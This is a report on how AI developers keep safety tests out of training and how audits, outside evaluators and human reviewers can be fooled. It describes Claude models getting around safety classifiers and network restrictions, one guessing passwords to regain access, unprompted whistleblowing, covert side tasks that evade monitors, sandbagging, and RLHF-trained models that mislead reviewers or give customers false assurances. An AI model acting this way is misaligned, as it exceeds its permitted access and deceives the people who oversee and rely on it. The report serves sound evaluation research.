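The evidence that the new environments worked is encouraging but indirect. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, took far fewer reckless and destructive actions than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and that its worst behaviour in internal use was less concerning than that of Mythos Preview. But Opus 4.8 is weaker than Mythos Preview, so it may have been less able to get around obstacles. The behaviour hasn't disappeared. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5, released in July, tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions,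 and in a few cases to use a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. One intermediate snapshot, accidentally logged out of a service, tried to get back in by guessing common passwords.

Anthropic's rule is to act on subtle faults only when it is confident it understands them, but it seems to have relaxed the rule for Mythos Preview. It believes gaps in what the training covered were an important cause of the behaviour. It also believes errors in the training environments may have contributed, and it was still correcting those separately.

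The fourth fault is whistleblowing, in which a model reports suspected wrongdoing on its own initiative. Anthropic has deliberately left it unfixed because the company hasn't done the analysis that a principled fix would need. This exposes customers to the fault for longer but keeps the tests for it informative. In tests of Opus 4.6 the behaviour was extremely rare but still occurred, and Anthropic advised customers to be cautious about giving the model broad freedom in settings that might appear to involve serious misconduct.

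### Reward code that could read the reasoning

Anthropic's monitoring relies partly on reading a model's chain of thought, so it works only if training hasn't taught the model to write reasoning that looks good. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it still did not train on the chain of thought. In its February report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic similarly said that it did not directly reward reasoning in training for appearing in any particular way.

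In April Anthropic disclosed that, because of a technical error, the code that calculates rewards could see the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, though Anthropic doesn't give their percentages or say when it found the error.

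How much this matters depends on how the reward code used the text. A program that compares a finished spreadsheet with the right answer will ignore the reasoning. But the reasoning could easily affect the score from a preference model, which rates text by what people tend to prefer. Anthropic says that preference models received the reasoning in some cases, but doesn't say how many.

In Redwood Research's scenario for OpenAI's similar accident, a grader that penalises rare remarks about wanting power would penalise about 15 attempts in every million. That accident affected 1.5% of episodes, compared with 8% for Mythos Preview, so the same scenario would give 80 per million for Mythos Preview. This figure is a ceiling because it assumes that all the affected reward code would react to such remarks, which is unlikely.

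Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but it considers it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to keep secrets. One test requires the model to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it wrote long chains of thought, compared with roughly zero for previous models. The error probably doesn't fully explain this increase, since Opus 4.6 had also trained with it and Mythos Preview was far more capable than its predecessors.

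Fixing the reward code doesn't necessarily remove the effect from later models, because Anthropic's models learn early in training by imitating transcripts from older ones. The company traces this chain of imitation back to models that did have some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

### What Anthropic claimed from model to model

The company's statements have become more detailed since February, and in some respects more cautious.

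| Model | On alignment tests and training | On graders seeing the reasoning | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February) | Not aware of any case of training on the tests | No error reported | Very low but not negligible |
| Mythos Preview (April) | No direct training on the tests, but findings influence training indirectly | About 8% of episodes | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
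| Opus 4.8 (May) | Monitoring similar to that for Mythos Preview | About 0.1% of episodes | Unchanged |
| Opus 5 (July) | Monitoring similar to that for Mythos Preview | No figure | Unchanged |

In February Anthropic also said that it had included some model-generated training data on behaviours such as sycophancy, but none on the most serious kinds of sabotage it tests for, such as undermining safety research or government decisions. Its April account of contamination doesn't repeat this assurance, but the account is partly redacted, so the assurance may still hold. The new environments for Mythos Preview make the line between training and testing harder to draw. Gaining unauthorised access is different from sabotaging research, but a model that learns to avoid one could do better on tests of the other without being more trustworthy in situations that neither the training nor the tests cover.

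The entries for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 mostly refer back to the Mythos Preview report. They compare how training was monitored, so it isn't clear whether Anthropic's promises about canary strings and cloned tests also cover these models. Anthropic gives no figure for Opus 5, which may mean that no reward code had access to its reasoning, but it doesn't say so in the part of the card that updates the evidence on alignment risk.

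The May card also reports that Opus 4.8 reasoned about its graders more often during training than earlier models had, and more often mentioned being tested during evaluations. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely to have undermined its conclusions, mainly because it saw little concerning behaviour in internal use and had based some of its audits on real work sessions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low" from the "very low" of earlier assessments, and the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the new rating. Anthropic attributes the increase to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations, in which Claude models had hacked outsiders, rather than to contaminated tests. The company had based its July rating of "very low" on its alignment evidence, but events outside the evaluation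 suite changed its assessment, much as internal use had done with Mythos Preview. The August report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

### Claude models judging Claude models

Keeping an audit out of training doesn't help if the auditor misses the problem. A June 2026 critique of the Opus 4.8 card pointed out that models from the same family had done much of the judging. Claude Opus 4.7 summarised Opus 4.8's training transcripts so that Anthropic could look for problems. Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 without safety training ran the audits. Opus 4.7 also scored how well Opus 4.8 followed Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have.

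As with the two detectors in the first section, a second judge adds little if it misses the same cases as the first. Models that share much of their training are likely to make the same mistakes.

Anthropic accepts that Opus 4.7's biases may have affected the scores. It tested whether Claude models give higher marks to work labelled as Claude's, and took the result as evidence that the problem was not large. The critic replied that the test detects favouritism towards a label, but a judge without it can still overlook the same kinds of deception as the model it judges. The critic wanted Anthropic to repeat the evaluations with more varied judges. That should help, though Wong and colleagues found that judges from other developers lost nearly as much accuracy as the judge used in training.

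A Claude model has also checked the training tasks. For the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic gave its full training code to Claude Opus 4.5 and asked it to score each reinforcement learning environment from 0 to 100 on how much it might encourage power-seeking. The model failed to grade a small minority of the environments, and none of the rest scored above 18. For Mythos Preview, people also looked through the highest-scoring environments and found nothing concerning.

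Planting faults on purpose is a better way to find out what the auditors miss, because people then know the right answer. Anthropic describes four exercises:

| Models with a planted fault | Auditor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A Claude Haiku 3.5 model fine-tuned to be subtly misaligned, with extra training to make this hard to discover | People | Found the fault and its cause |
| Ten Claude Sonnet 3.5 models instructed to behave oddly | Automated audit | Identified 7 of 10 |
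| Four Claude Sonnet 4 models trained to be subtly misaligned in a realistic way | Automated audit | Rated all four as less aligned than their normal counterparts |
| Three Claude Sonnet 4.5 models trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it | A person working with an automated agent | Identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models |

One of the three misses in the second exercise was a model that quietly underperformed on research. An auditor can easily mistake this behavior for a lack of skill, and it is one of the main dangers that Anthropic's risk reports consider. In the third exercise, a short manual review found alarming deception in all four misaligned models, but it also found milder problems in the normal models, caused by the way Anthropic had trained them.

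Taken at face value, the second exercise suggests that an audit catches 70% of bad candidates and never flags a good one. If 20% of candidates are bad, as in the detector example in the first section, 7% of those that pass are still bad. Because the exercise used only ten models, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%, which would make the share of bad candidates among those that pass anywhere from about 14% to 2%. A capable model that was trying to hide its faults would be harder to catch than any of these, except perhaps the first.

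Audits are also too small to reliably find rare behaviour. The main audit of Opus 4.8 had about 2,600 sessions. If a model misbehaves in one session in 10,000, an audit this size has only a 23% chance of seeing it, assuming that audit sessions resemble ordinary ones. Auditors improve the odds by trying to provoke misbehaviour, but only for the kinds they think of. Monitoring real use covers far more sessions, so Anthropic has good reason to count it as part of its test layer.

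### What outsiders have checked

The UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, both tested the behaviour of the finished Opus 4.8, and the institute also tested Opus 5. These tests are evidence about contamination because Anthropic can't have trained on scenarios it hasn't seen. If a model did well on Anthropic's tests and much worse on the institute's, overfitting would be an obvious possible explanation. But the institute ran its version of the audit on fewer scenarios than Anthropic did, so it could miss a narrow fault.

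METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively agrees with the "low" risk rating for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, but complains that Anthropic's decisions about risk thresholds are ultimately "a function of vibes".

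Nearly all the claims about training rest on Anthropic's word. Anthropic says that it didn't train on its alignment evaluations or build copies of them, that the corrective data came from a separate distribution, and that the new environments for Mythos Preview were unlike the tests. The 8% figure also rests on Anthropic's word, although a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing error. Anthropic redacted parts of its April account of contamination to protect intellectual property. It makes the full text available to its technical staff, including an internal team that stress-tests its risk reports, and has promised it to some outside reviewers.

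In 2025 one of the Claude 4 card's co-authors raised the idea that neutral experts might one day skim the tens of thousands of pages of examples and small evaluations in Anthropic's internal documents and say whether they agreed with its conclusions. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having an assessor embedded in the company, who could also look at the training process itself. The assessor could easily search the training data for canary strings, but reworded copies of tests would be much harder to find. It would also be much harder to learn how many times a team had returned to the same audit before a fix worked, unless Anthropic keeps the kind of log that the FDA asks medical software companies to keep.

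## Google's separate release evaluations and the double-blind pilot

Anthropic's three-way split applies to data, while Google also separates the people who do the testing. The staff who build a Gemini model test it during development, and a different group tests it for governance and review. In August 2026 Google reported that two outside organisations had also tested a Gemini model, using prompts that Google couldn't read.

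### Development and assurance evaluations

Google's *Evaluate model and system for safety* is a guide for developers, based on the company's own practice with Gemini. Its list of safety tests includes red teaming, in which specialists attack the model in a fairly unstructured way, and evaluations by outside experts. It divides the rest of the testing in two:

| | Development evaluations | Assurance evaluations |
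|---|---|---|
| When | Throughout training and fine-tuning | Usually after key milestones or training runs |
| Who | The Gemini team | A group outside the model team |
| Purpose | Checking progress towards the launch criteria, and whether fixes work | Governance and review |
| Test material | Hostile queries aimed at one policy, and public benchmarks | Strictly managed datasets |
| What returns to training | Results the team can optimise for | High-level insights only |

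In its first Gemini report, which HackerNoon reprinted, Google said it uses development evaluations for "hill-climbing", so it expects their scores to become optimistic. The guide recommends keeping assurance evaluation data out of training because otherwise "results could overfit to data, failing to represent out-of-distribution queries" (queries unlike those the model trained on).

Google applies this advice to classifiers as well as to the model. Many chatbots have a separate classifier that blocks dangerous requests or answers. If the classifier was trained on the test prompts, it will block them reliably, and the product will look safer than it is, even if the language model was never trained on them.

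The first report called the assurance datasets "strictly held-out", while the guide, last updated in November 2024, calls them "strictly managed". The newer wording is weaker because developers could sometimes see a managed dataset, although the guide still recommends held-out data. Google's 2026 *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* still describes the rule about people and feedback, but for manual red teaming, where specialists outside the model team pass back high-level findings. Red teaming is separate from assurance evaluation, so this doesn't show whether the assurance prompts are still hidden.

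### What a summary gives away

Suppose people use 30 tricks to get harmful answers out of a chatbot, and the assurance prompts cover ten of them. The model fails 10% of the time with each trick. The assessors keep their prompts secret and report only which kinds of trick work. The engineers then write their own training examples for those ten, which cuts the failure rate on them to 2%. The training also helps slightly with the other 20, where the rate falls to 8%. The next assurance evaluation will show a failure rate of 2%, but the true rate is 6% if people use all the tricks equally often.

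Nobody has leaked a prompt, but the assurance score now understates the failure rate by a factor of three because the engineers used the summary to decide what to work on.

Vaguer feedback would protect the test better, but it would be less useful for fixing faults. For example, "the model fails too often on self-harm" reveals less than "the model fails on self-harm when the user claims to be a nurse". Running assurance evaluations only at milestones also helps because it limits the number of rounds, and each round reveals something about the hidden tests, especially if the feedback is detailed. A separate set of tests that covers different tricks and never feeds back into training would show how far the improvement extends.

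Tests of dangerous capabilities are less vulnerable to this problem, because a model passes them by scoring low. A model that had trained on the questions in a virology test would probably score higher, and Google would judge it more dangerous than it was. Google is more likely to underestimate the danger when a model refuses to answer or deliberately underperforms.

### Two teams, one employer

Google's arrangement matches the industry's stated norm. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, recommends "appropriate separation of duties between assessment and development teams to increase objectivity". It also advises developers to check whether low scores come from refusals or deliberate underperformance, to give assessors enough resources, and to make clear who is accountable for acting on the results. The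 forum presents these recommendations as a snapshot of emerging practice, and they are not binding.

Although the assessors are separate from the developers, both teams work for executives who want to launch the model, and the company decides what to publish.

In spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing a safety report. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had completed its assurance evaluations before the release. A governance expert quoted by Fortune called the information about safety evaluations in the six-page model card that followed "meager". Google may well have done everything it claimed, but outsiders couldn't tell what the second team had found or whether it had objected.

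Outside reviewers can find problems that the company missed. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues examined Google DeepMind's public safety case on scheming, a structured argument that a model lacks the ability to scheme. They found substantive new concerns that affected the argument's scope and how far decision-makers could rely on it. They warn that confirmation bias and conflicted incentives can weaken developers' safety cases for their own systems. An assessment team within the company would share some of those incentives.

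Assessors may also test a different version of the model from the one released. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that outside testers examined "a similar earlier version". Google also used an earlier version for its own full set of tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It then compared the versions using general capability evaluations, found no material change, and did limited extra testing on the final version. This saves a lot of expert time, and general benchmarks would probably reveal a large jump in ability, but they'd be less likely to reveal a narrow change, such as a new willingness to answer one kind of question.

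### How to test a model without revealing the test

Outside assessors have had to choose between two flawed ways of testing a model. If they use the developer's ordinary interface, the developer receives the prompts, as it does with ARC Prize's semi-private puzzles. The assessor can't verify a promise not to keep them, and even an honest developer could accidentally train on old logs. If the developer instead sends the assessor the model's weights, it risks losing control of its most valuable asset. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem, because each side needs something that the other wants to keep secret. They found that existing methods rarely considered the assessor's privacy.

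*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the first attempt to solve this problem with a company's real model and another organisation's real test. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap version of Gemini. The non-profit OpenMined supplied the software, PySyft. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, ran the first evaluation with prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that produces benchmarks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran the second with its own prompts, designed to elicit content harmful in Singapore's context.

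| Item | Who supplied it | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Google | Google, but neither assessor |
| Test prompts | MLCommons for AVERI's run, the Singapore institute for its own | The assessor, but not Google |
| Model's answers | The model, during the test | The assessor, but not Google |
| Code that runs the model | Google | Google in full, AVERI only in part |

The pilot brought the weights and the prompts together inside a secure enclave, where the processor encrypts everything in memory. The processor creates a new encryption key when the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. No software can read the key, including that of the cloud company that owns the machine.

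Encryption hides the data from the machine's owner, but the two users also need to know which program is handling it. So the enclave produces an attestation, a signed description of its software. As each layer of software loads, the system calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. The chip signs these hashes using a secret its manufacturer built into it, and the manufacturer's certificates let anyone confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip. Each user sends its data only if all the hashes match the ones it expects. Each user also supplies a random number that must appear in the attestation, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one.

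Trask and colleagues set out the whole procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer collects its weights and the code that runs the model, and the assessor collects its prompts and test code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Both ask the enclave for its signed description.
4. If necessary, they exchange mock versions of the model or test, so that each can write code that will work with the other's real material.
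5. Both upload their material and code, with any secret passages of code blacked out.
6. Each reviews the other's code and approves or rejects it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever party they agreed on.

The blacked-out passages are the hardest part, because code that an assessor can't read might copy the prompts out of the enclave. To prevent this, PySyft uses a list of permitted operations. A model's code consists largely of elementary operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, that reveal no trade secret and can't send anything over a network. The software checks that the hidden passages use only operations on the list, so the assessor knows the passages can't send the prompts out, even without seeing how Google has arranged the operations.

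OpenMined had rehearsed the method in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the rehearsal used a public model, GPT-2, and part of a public biology dataset, so no real secrets were at risk. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that Anthropic could also read the code that fed in the questions.

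### What the pilot cost and what AVERI had to trust

The pilot ran on a single NVIDIA H100 processor in Google's cloud. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%, a figure they took from NVIDIA and didn't measure in the pilot. They found that most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review, which faster chips don't reduce. Larger models will also add technical overhead, because they need many processors with encrypted connections between them.

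AVERI took no payment, according to MINT Research's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers, then gave Google a confidential report. Nobody published a safety score, so the public learned that the method works but not how safe the model is. Encryption doesn't affect the separate dispute over what assessors may publish.

The pilot also fell short of its own design in three ways, all of which Trask and colleagues disclose:

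- Gemini uses some proprietary components, and rewriting the model without them would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all the code or check it against the list of permitted operations. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it.
- Outsiders can read the source code of the enclave's operating system but can't rebuild an identical copy, because each build includes a private signing key. They have to rely partly on an external check of Google's build process.
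- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

The third point is a problem because Google was also the company from which AVERI wanted to hide the prompts. Google owned the machines too, but enclaves are meant to protect users from the machine's owner, and under a full design no one could read the data unless the chip's manufacturer colluded with Google. Routing the verification through Google weakens that protection. AVERI's confidence therefore rested partly on trusting Google, though much less than if it had sent the prompts through the ordinary interface. None of this suggests that Google saw the prompts.

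### What encryption can't fix

An enclave keeps prompts out of the developer's logs and, later, its training data. This addresses contamination, but a result can still be misleading for other reasons.

Secrecy makes faults in a test harder to find, as it does for the hidden part of SWE-bench Pro. In a double-blind test, the developer can't point out that a prompt is ambiguous or that the assessor has graded an answer wrongly. Grading safety answers is difficult even for careful people. MLCommons (2026) cites a finding by Messing that disagreement between graders over particular items accounts for 44–61% of the variance in measurements of language models' safety. An assessor could show the developer retired prompts, which would reveal faults without damaging the current test.

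The model may also recognise the test, because it has to read the prompts even though Google's staff can't. As a rough indication of this ability, Google reports that Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 challenges designed to measure situational awareness, a model's understanding of its own circumstances.

Finally, the developer may release a different version from the one tested. Bucknall and colleagues say the most commercially useful version of a model may not be the one that does best in an audit, which gives a developer a reason to swap them. The version of Maverick that Meta had ranked on Chatbot Arena wasn't the one it released. Google's outside testers examined an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, though there is no suggestion of bad faith. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version an identifier that reveals nothing else about it. An enclave could record a fingerprint of the weights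 it ran, but the assessor would also need a trustworthy fingerprint from the servers that run the public version. A cruder check would be to send the same harmless questions to the tested and public versions and compare the answers.

The pilot avoided the hardest form of this problem because it tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had been generally available since July 2025. Before a launch, the developer may still be changing the model every few days, and the legal agreements and code review would have to fit into the same schedule.

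Hiding the prompts doesn't prevent adaptive reuse either. AVERI's confidential report to Google included qualitative findings, which can guide engineers as the assurance team's summaries can. If AVERI used the same prompts to test the next Gemini model, Google might have improved on the weaknesses those prompts measure without having read them.

### Replacing the prompts in AILuminate

AVERI could use fresh prompts because MLCommons keeps reserve sets that have never been run on any model. The prompts came from AILuminate, a benchmark that scores chatbots on 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, hate and self-harm. The pilot covered chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and several other hazards.

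In normal use, AILuminate has 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 secret ones for the official test. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes what a developer can do with each set:

| Test | Prompts | Grader | May the developer publish the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200, public | Open-source | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | Open-source | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | AILuminate's private grader | No |
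| Official | 12,000, secret | AILuminate's private grader | Yes |

The online practice test and the official test share a grader, so a developer can keep adjusting its model until the practice score is high enough and then take the official test. The official test's new prompts will expose a model that has memorised the practice set, but not one that has learned to exploit the grader.

The official prompts are not completely hidden either. The tested model has to be available through a hosting service or a developer's interface, so whoever runs the model receives the secret prompts each time. MLCommons has also described the demo set inconsistently. *Technical Users* describes it as a sample of the official test, which would make a tenth of the secret prompts public, while MLCommons described it on release as part of the practice set. The second description is more plausible, since MLCommons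 keeps the official set private to prevent gaming.

Prompts can also become less useful without leaking. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version of Google's main cybersecurity test, which leaves little room to measure improvement in later models. In the second version, it solved none of the 13 challenges from start to finish.

MLCommons plans to replace prompts when measurements show that they have stopped distinguishing between models, instead of on a fixed schedule. It is borrowing from item response theory, the statistics behind school and medical licensing exams. In the simplest version of the theory, each prompt has a difficulty b, each model has an ability θ, and the probability of a safe answer is

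P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

If a model answers a prompt safely with probability P, the information its answer gives about the model's ability is P(1 − P). This is 0.25 when P is 50% and about 0.02 when P is 98%, so a tester would need roughly 13 prompts of the second kind to learn as much as from one of the first. As models improve, they answer more prompts safely almost every time, and the benchmark becomes less precise even though it still has 12,000 prompts.

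When MLCommons retires prompts, it intends to recalculate the balance of hazards, difficulty and language across the whole set and commission new prompts to fill the gaps. Without this step, a model's score could change simply because the replacements were easier. Google has a similar problem when it updates the queries in its automated safety evaluations, and it warns in the Gemini 3.5 Flash card that the results aren't directly comparable with those in earlier cards. Running an older model on the new queries would allow a direct comparison.

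Rotating the prompts can also reveal a leak. Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe answers to 5% of new prompts but only 1% of the old official ones, because copies of the old ones have reached its training data. If MLCommons replaces 1,000 of the 12,000 prompts, the 4-point gap is nearly six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The FDA asks for the same comparison between reused and new cases, but medical test sets are usually too small to show a difference so clearly. The comparison depends on the new prompts being as hard as the old ones, so MLCommons has to measure their difficulty first.

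AILuminate scored 75 out of 100 for longevity on BenchRisk, a framework for rating benchmarks, compared with a median of 5 for the 26 benchmarks covered. The score rates the protections in AILuminate's design and doesn't measure how long its prompts last. In April 2026 MLCommons was still building the first parts of the rotation system, so it had reserve sets but no tested rule for when to use them.

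## Human reviewers: how they are fooled and how review is organised against it

New prompts keep a benchmark's questions fresh, but someone still has to judge the answers. Developers tend to turn to people when they distrust an automated grader, and several of the experiments described earlier treated human marks as correct. But people have blind spots too, and a model trained on their ratings can learn to exploit those blind spots.

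### Wrong answers that sound right

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model against a reward model that was itself trained on people's ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes a model better at its task or only better at convincing people.

The study used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

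For the reading task, the team tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar questions and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. It had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so it based the reward on how reviewers had checked programs in a pilot study. They wrote two or three simple tests per program, so training rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests.

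The team then asked 35 freelancers to judge the reading answers and ten students to judge the programs. The freelancers had three minutes for each answer and could see the passage. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Reviewers earned more for correct verdicts, and the team didn't tell them whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and training grader | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
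|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar questions | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Reviewers approved 6 to 14 percentage points more answers overall, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In the first reading experiment, reviewers' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. Lack of effort doesn't explain the errors, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

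After RLHF, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself partway through an argument. The programming model wrote tangled code with few helper functions, so the students gave up reading it and relied on running tests. Wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests a student wrote. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the problem's full test set. The model's wrong program from before RLHF passed 58.3% but failed the student's first test.

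The people who judged the reading answers had not supplied any of the ratings used to train the reward models. Those ratings came from participants in an earlier study and from visitors to Chatbot Arena. A developer who brought in new raters but gave them the same three minutes could therefore still approve a model that had only become more persuasive.

### Was the training realistic?

The experiment has a serious flaw. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the team had trained the reading model on only the opening of each passage. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of these openings didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given no passage at all. In most cases neither model had the information needed to identify the right answer, so training could reward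 little except a convincing argument.

Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could read it, and changed the prompts. Accuracy rose above 70%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little but the reward hacking didn't return, so the original result depended on more than the missing text.

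Wen's team replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a post that also sets out the criticism in full. They argue that common training software cuts long texts in this way, and that a reward model without the passage is like a person who has no time to check a long document. They stand by their claim that the deception was unintended.

The critics repeated one of the three settings and did not rerun the human study. The programming result looks more reliable. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

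The critics' results don't change the finding that people accepted more of the trained models' wrong answers. But the reading experiments tested training with a grader that can't check the answer, and they don't show that ordinary RLHF has the same effect. The critics accept that optimising for user feedback has misled people in real products, and a user who asks a chatbot for advice often can't check the answer either.

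### Raters who can't check

Later experiments reproduced the problem in that setting. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a shopping assistant that had trained for users' immediate satisfaction. The assistant could see a product's features, while the customer could see only the price. When the product lacked the feature the customer wanted, the assistant claimed that it had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. When the assistant had no information about the feature, false assurances rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The model's internal estimates of the truth hadn't become much worse. It had mostly stopped reporting them. (A model judge classified the claims.)

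In a related experiment, *RLHS* (2025), satisfaction ratings rose steadily during training while the real value to the customer fell sharply. When the ratings came after a simulation of what happened next, such as the customer discovering that a television doesn't have an 8K screen, training improved that value. This suggests that a release review should ask people to judge an answer after they have tried to use it.

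Rewarding persuasion alone has a similar effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded a model only for changing a simulated reader's mind. The model became more persuasive, and one version made up more than twice as many claims. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), also a simulation study, found that models learned targeted forms of manipulation that standard evaluations may miss.

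These studies simulated the people. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used real participants, though it instructed the model to mislead them instead of training it to. Participants answered 30 tricky questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without this feedback, the always-right assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%.

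A reviewer who never learns the right answers may keep trusting a model that is always wrong. Conversations were much more persuasive than a one-line hint, which is a reason to have reviewers judge finished work without discussing it with the candidate model.

### What project maintainers rejected

Despite these weaknesses, people catch faults that automated tests miss. METR measured how many in *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that OpenAI stopped using in February 2026, counts a change as correct if it passes the project's tests. METR asked people who maintain such projects whether they would accept such changes.

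Four maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR told them that the changes had passed automated tests, but did not say who had written each one. They accepted each change or asked for revisions, and gave a reason.

METR also mixed in 47 changes that human programmers had written and the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% would score 50%.

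Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 points lower when maintainers graded the changes than when tests did, or 35 points lower without the adjustment. Some rejections were for style or the project's standards, but others were for breaking other code or failing to fix the reported problem.

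The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on only 47 human changes. The true acceptance rate for human changes could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. The model with 34% would have an adjusted score of 62% at the low end of that range and 42% at the high end. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer can revise a change after criticism, and METR cautions that newer models may do better.

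The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Because the study had only one pytest maintainer, it is unclear whether the AI changes to pytest were worse or its maintainer was stricter.

### Choosing the work and the reviewers

A release review should start with a random sample, drawn by someone outside the model team, because a hand-picked sample mostly tests what the picker had in mind. A random sample also lets the developer estimate how common serious faults are. If reviewers read 300 random answers and correctly find no serious faults, the true rate is probably below 1%, since a model with a 1% rate would produce 300 answers without one only about 5% of the time. To find rarer faults, the developer can draw more answers from risky subjects, such as medication, and give each of those answers less weight in the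 overall estimate.

The developer should mix the candidate's answers with the current model's and hide which is which. Reviewers who know which model is new may favour it, or look harder for its mistakes. Hiding the label may not be enough, and METR concedes that maintainers could have recognised AI-written code from its style. *Software Delegation Contracts* (2026) hid the labels and shuffled the order of coding agents' reports, but its reviewers, which were language models, could still recognise reports that followed a template. To check for this, the developer can have reviewers guess the source after each verdict. If the two sources are equally common and reviewers guess more than about 57% of 200 items correctly, they can probably recognise the candidate by its style.

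Each reviewer should get a random mix of answers from the candidate and the current model, which prevents the problem METR had with pytest. If a strict reviewer gets most of the candidate's answers and a lenient one gets most of the current model's, the candidate will look worse than it is.

Reviewers should be people who did not label the training data, because the model may have learned the labellers' particular weaknesses. But Wen's reviewers hadn't labelled it either, and the trained models still fooled them, so the review conditions have to change too. In Wen's reading task, groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers, so people could find the truth given enough time. A developer could send a random tenth of the sample to reviewers with no time limit and compare their verdicts with the quick ones. If the quick reviewers approve 90% of these answers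 and the slow ones 75%, the developer should rely on the lower figure.

### Planted items

A developer can measure how often reviewers miss mistakes by planting answers it knows to be wrong. It can also plant good answers to measure how often reviewers reject good work. METR's 47 human-written changes served this purpose, and without them the maintainers' strictness would have looked like a fault in the models.

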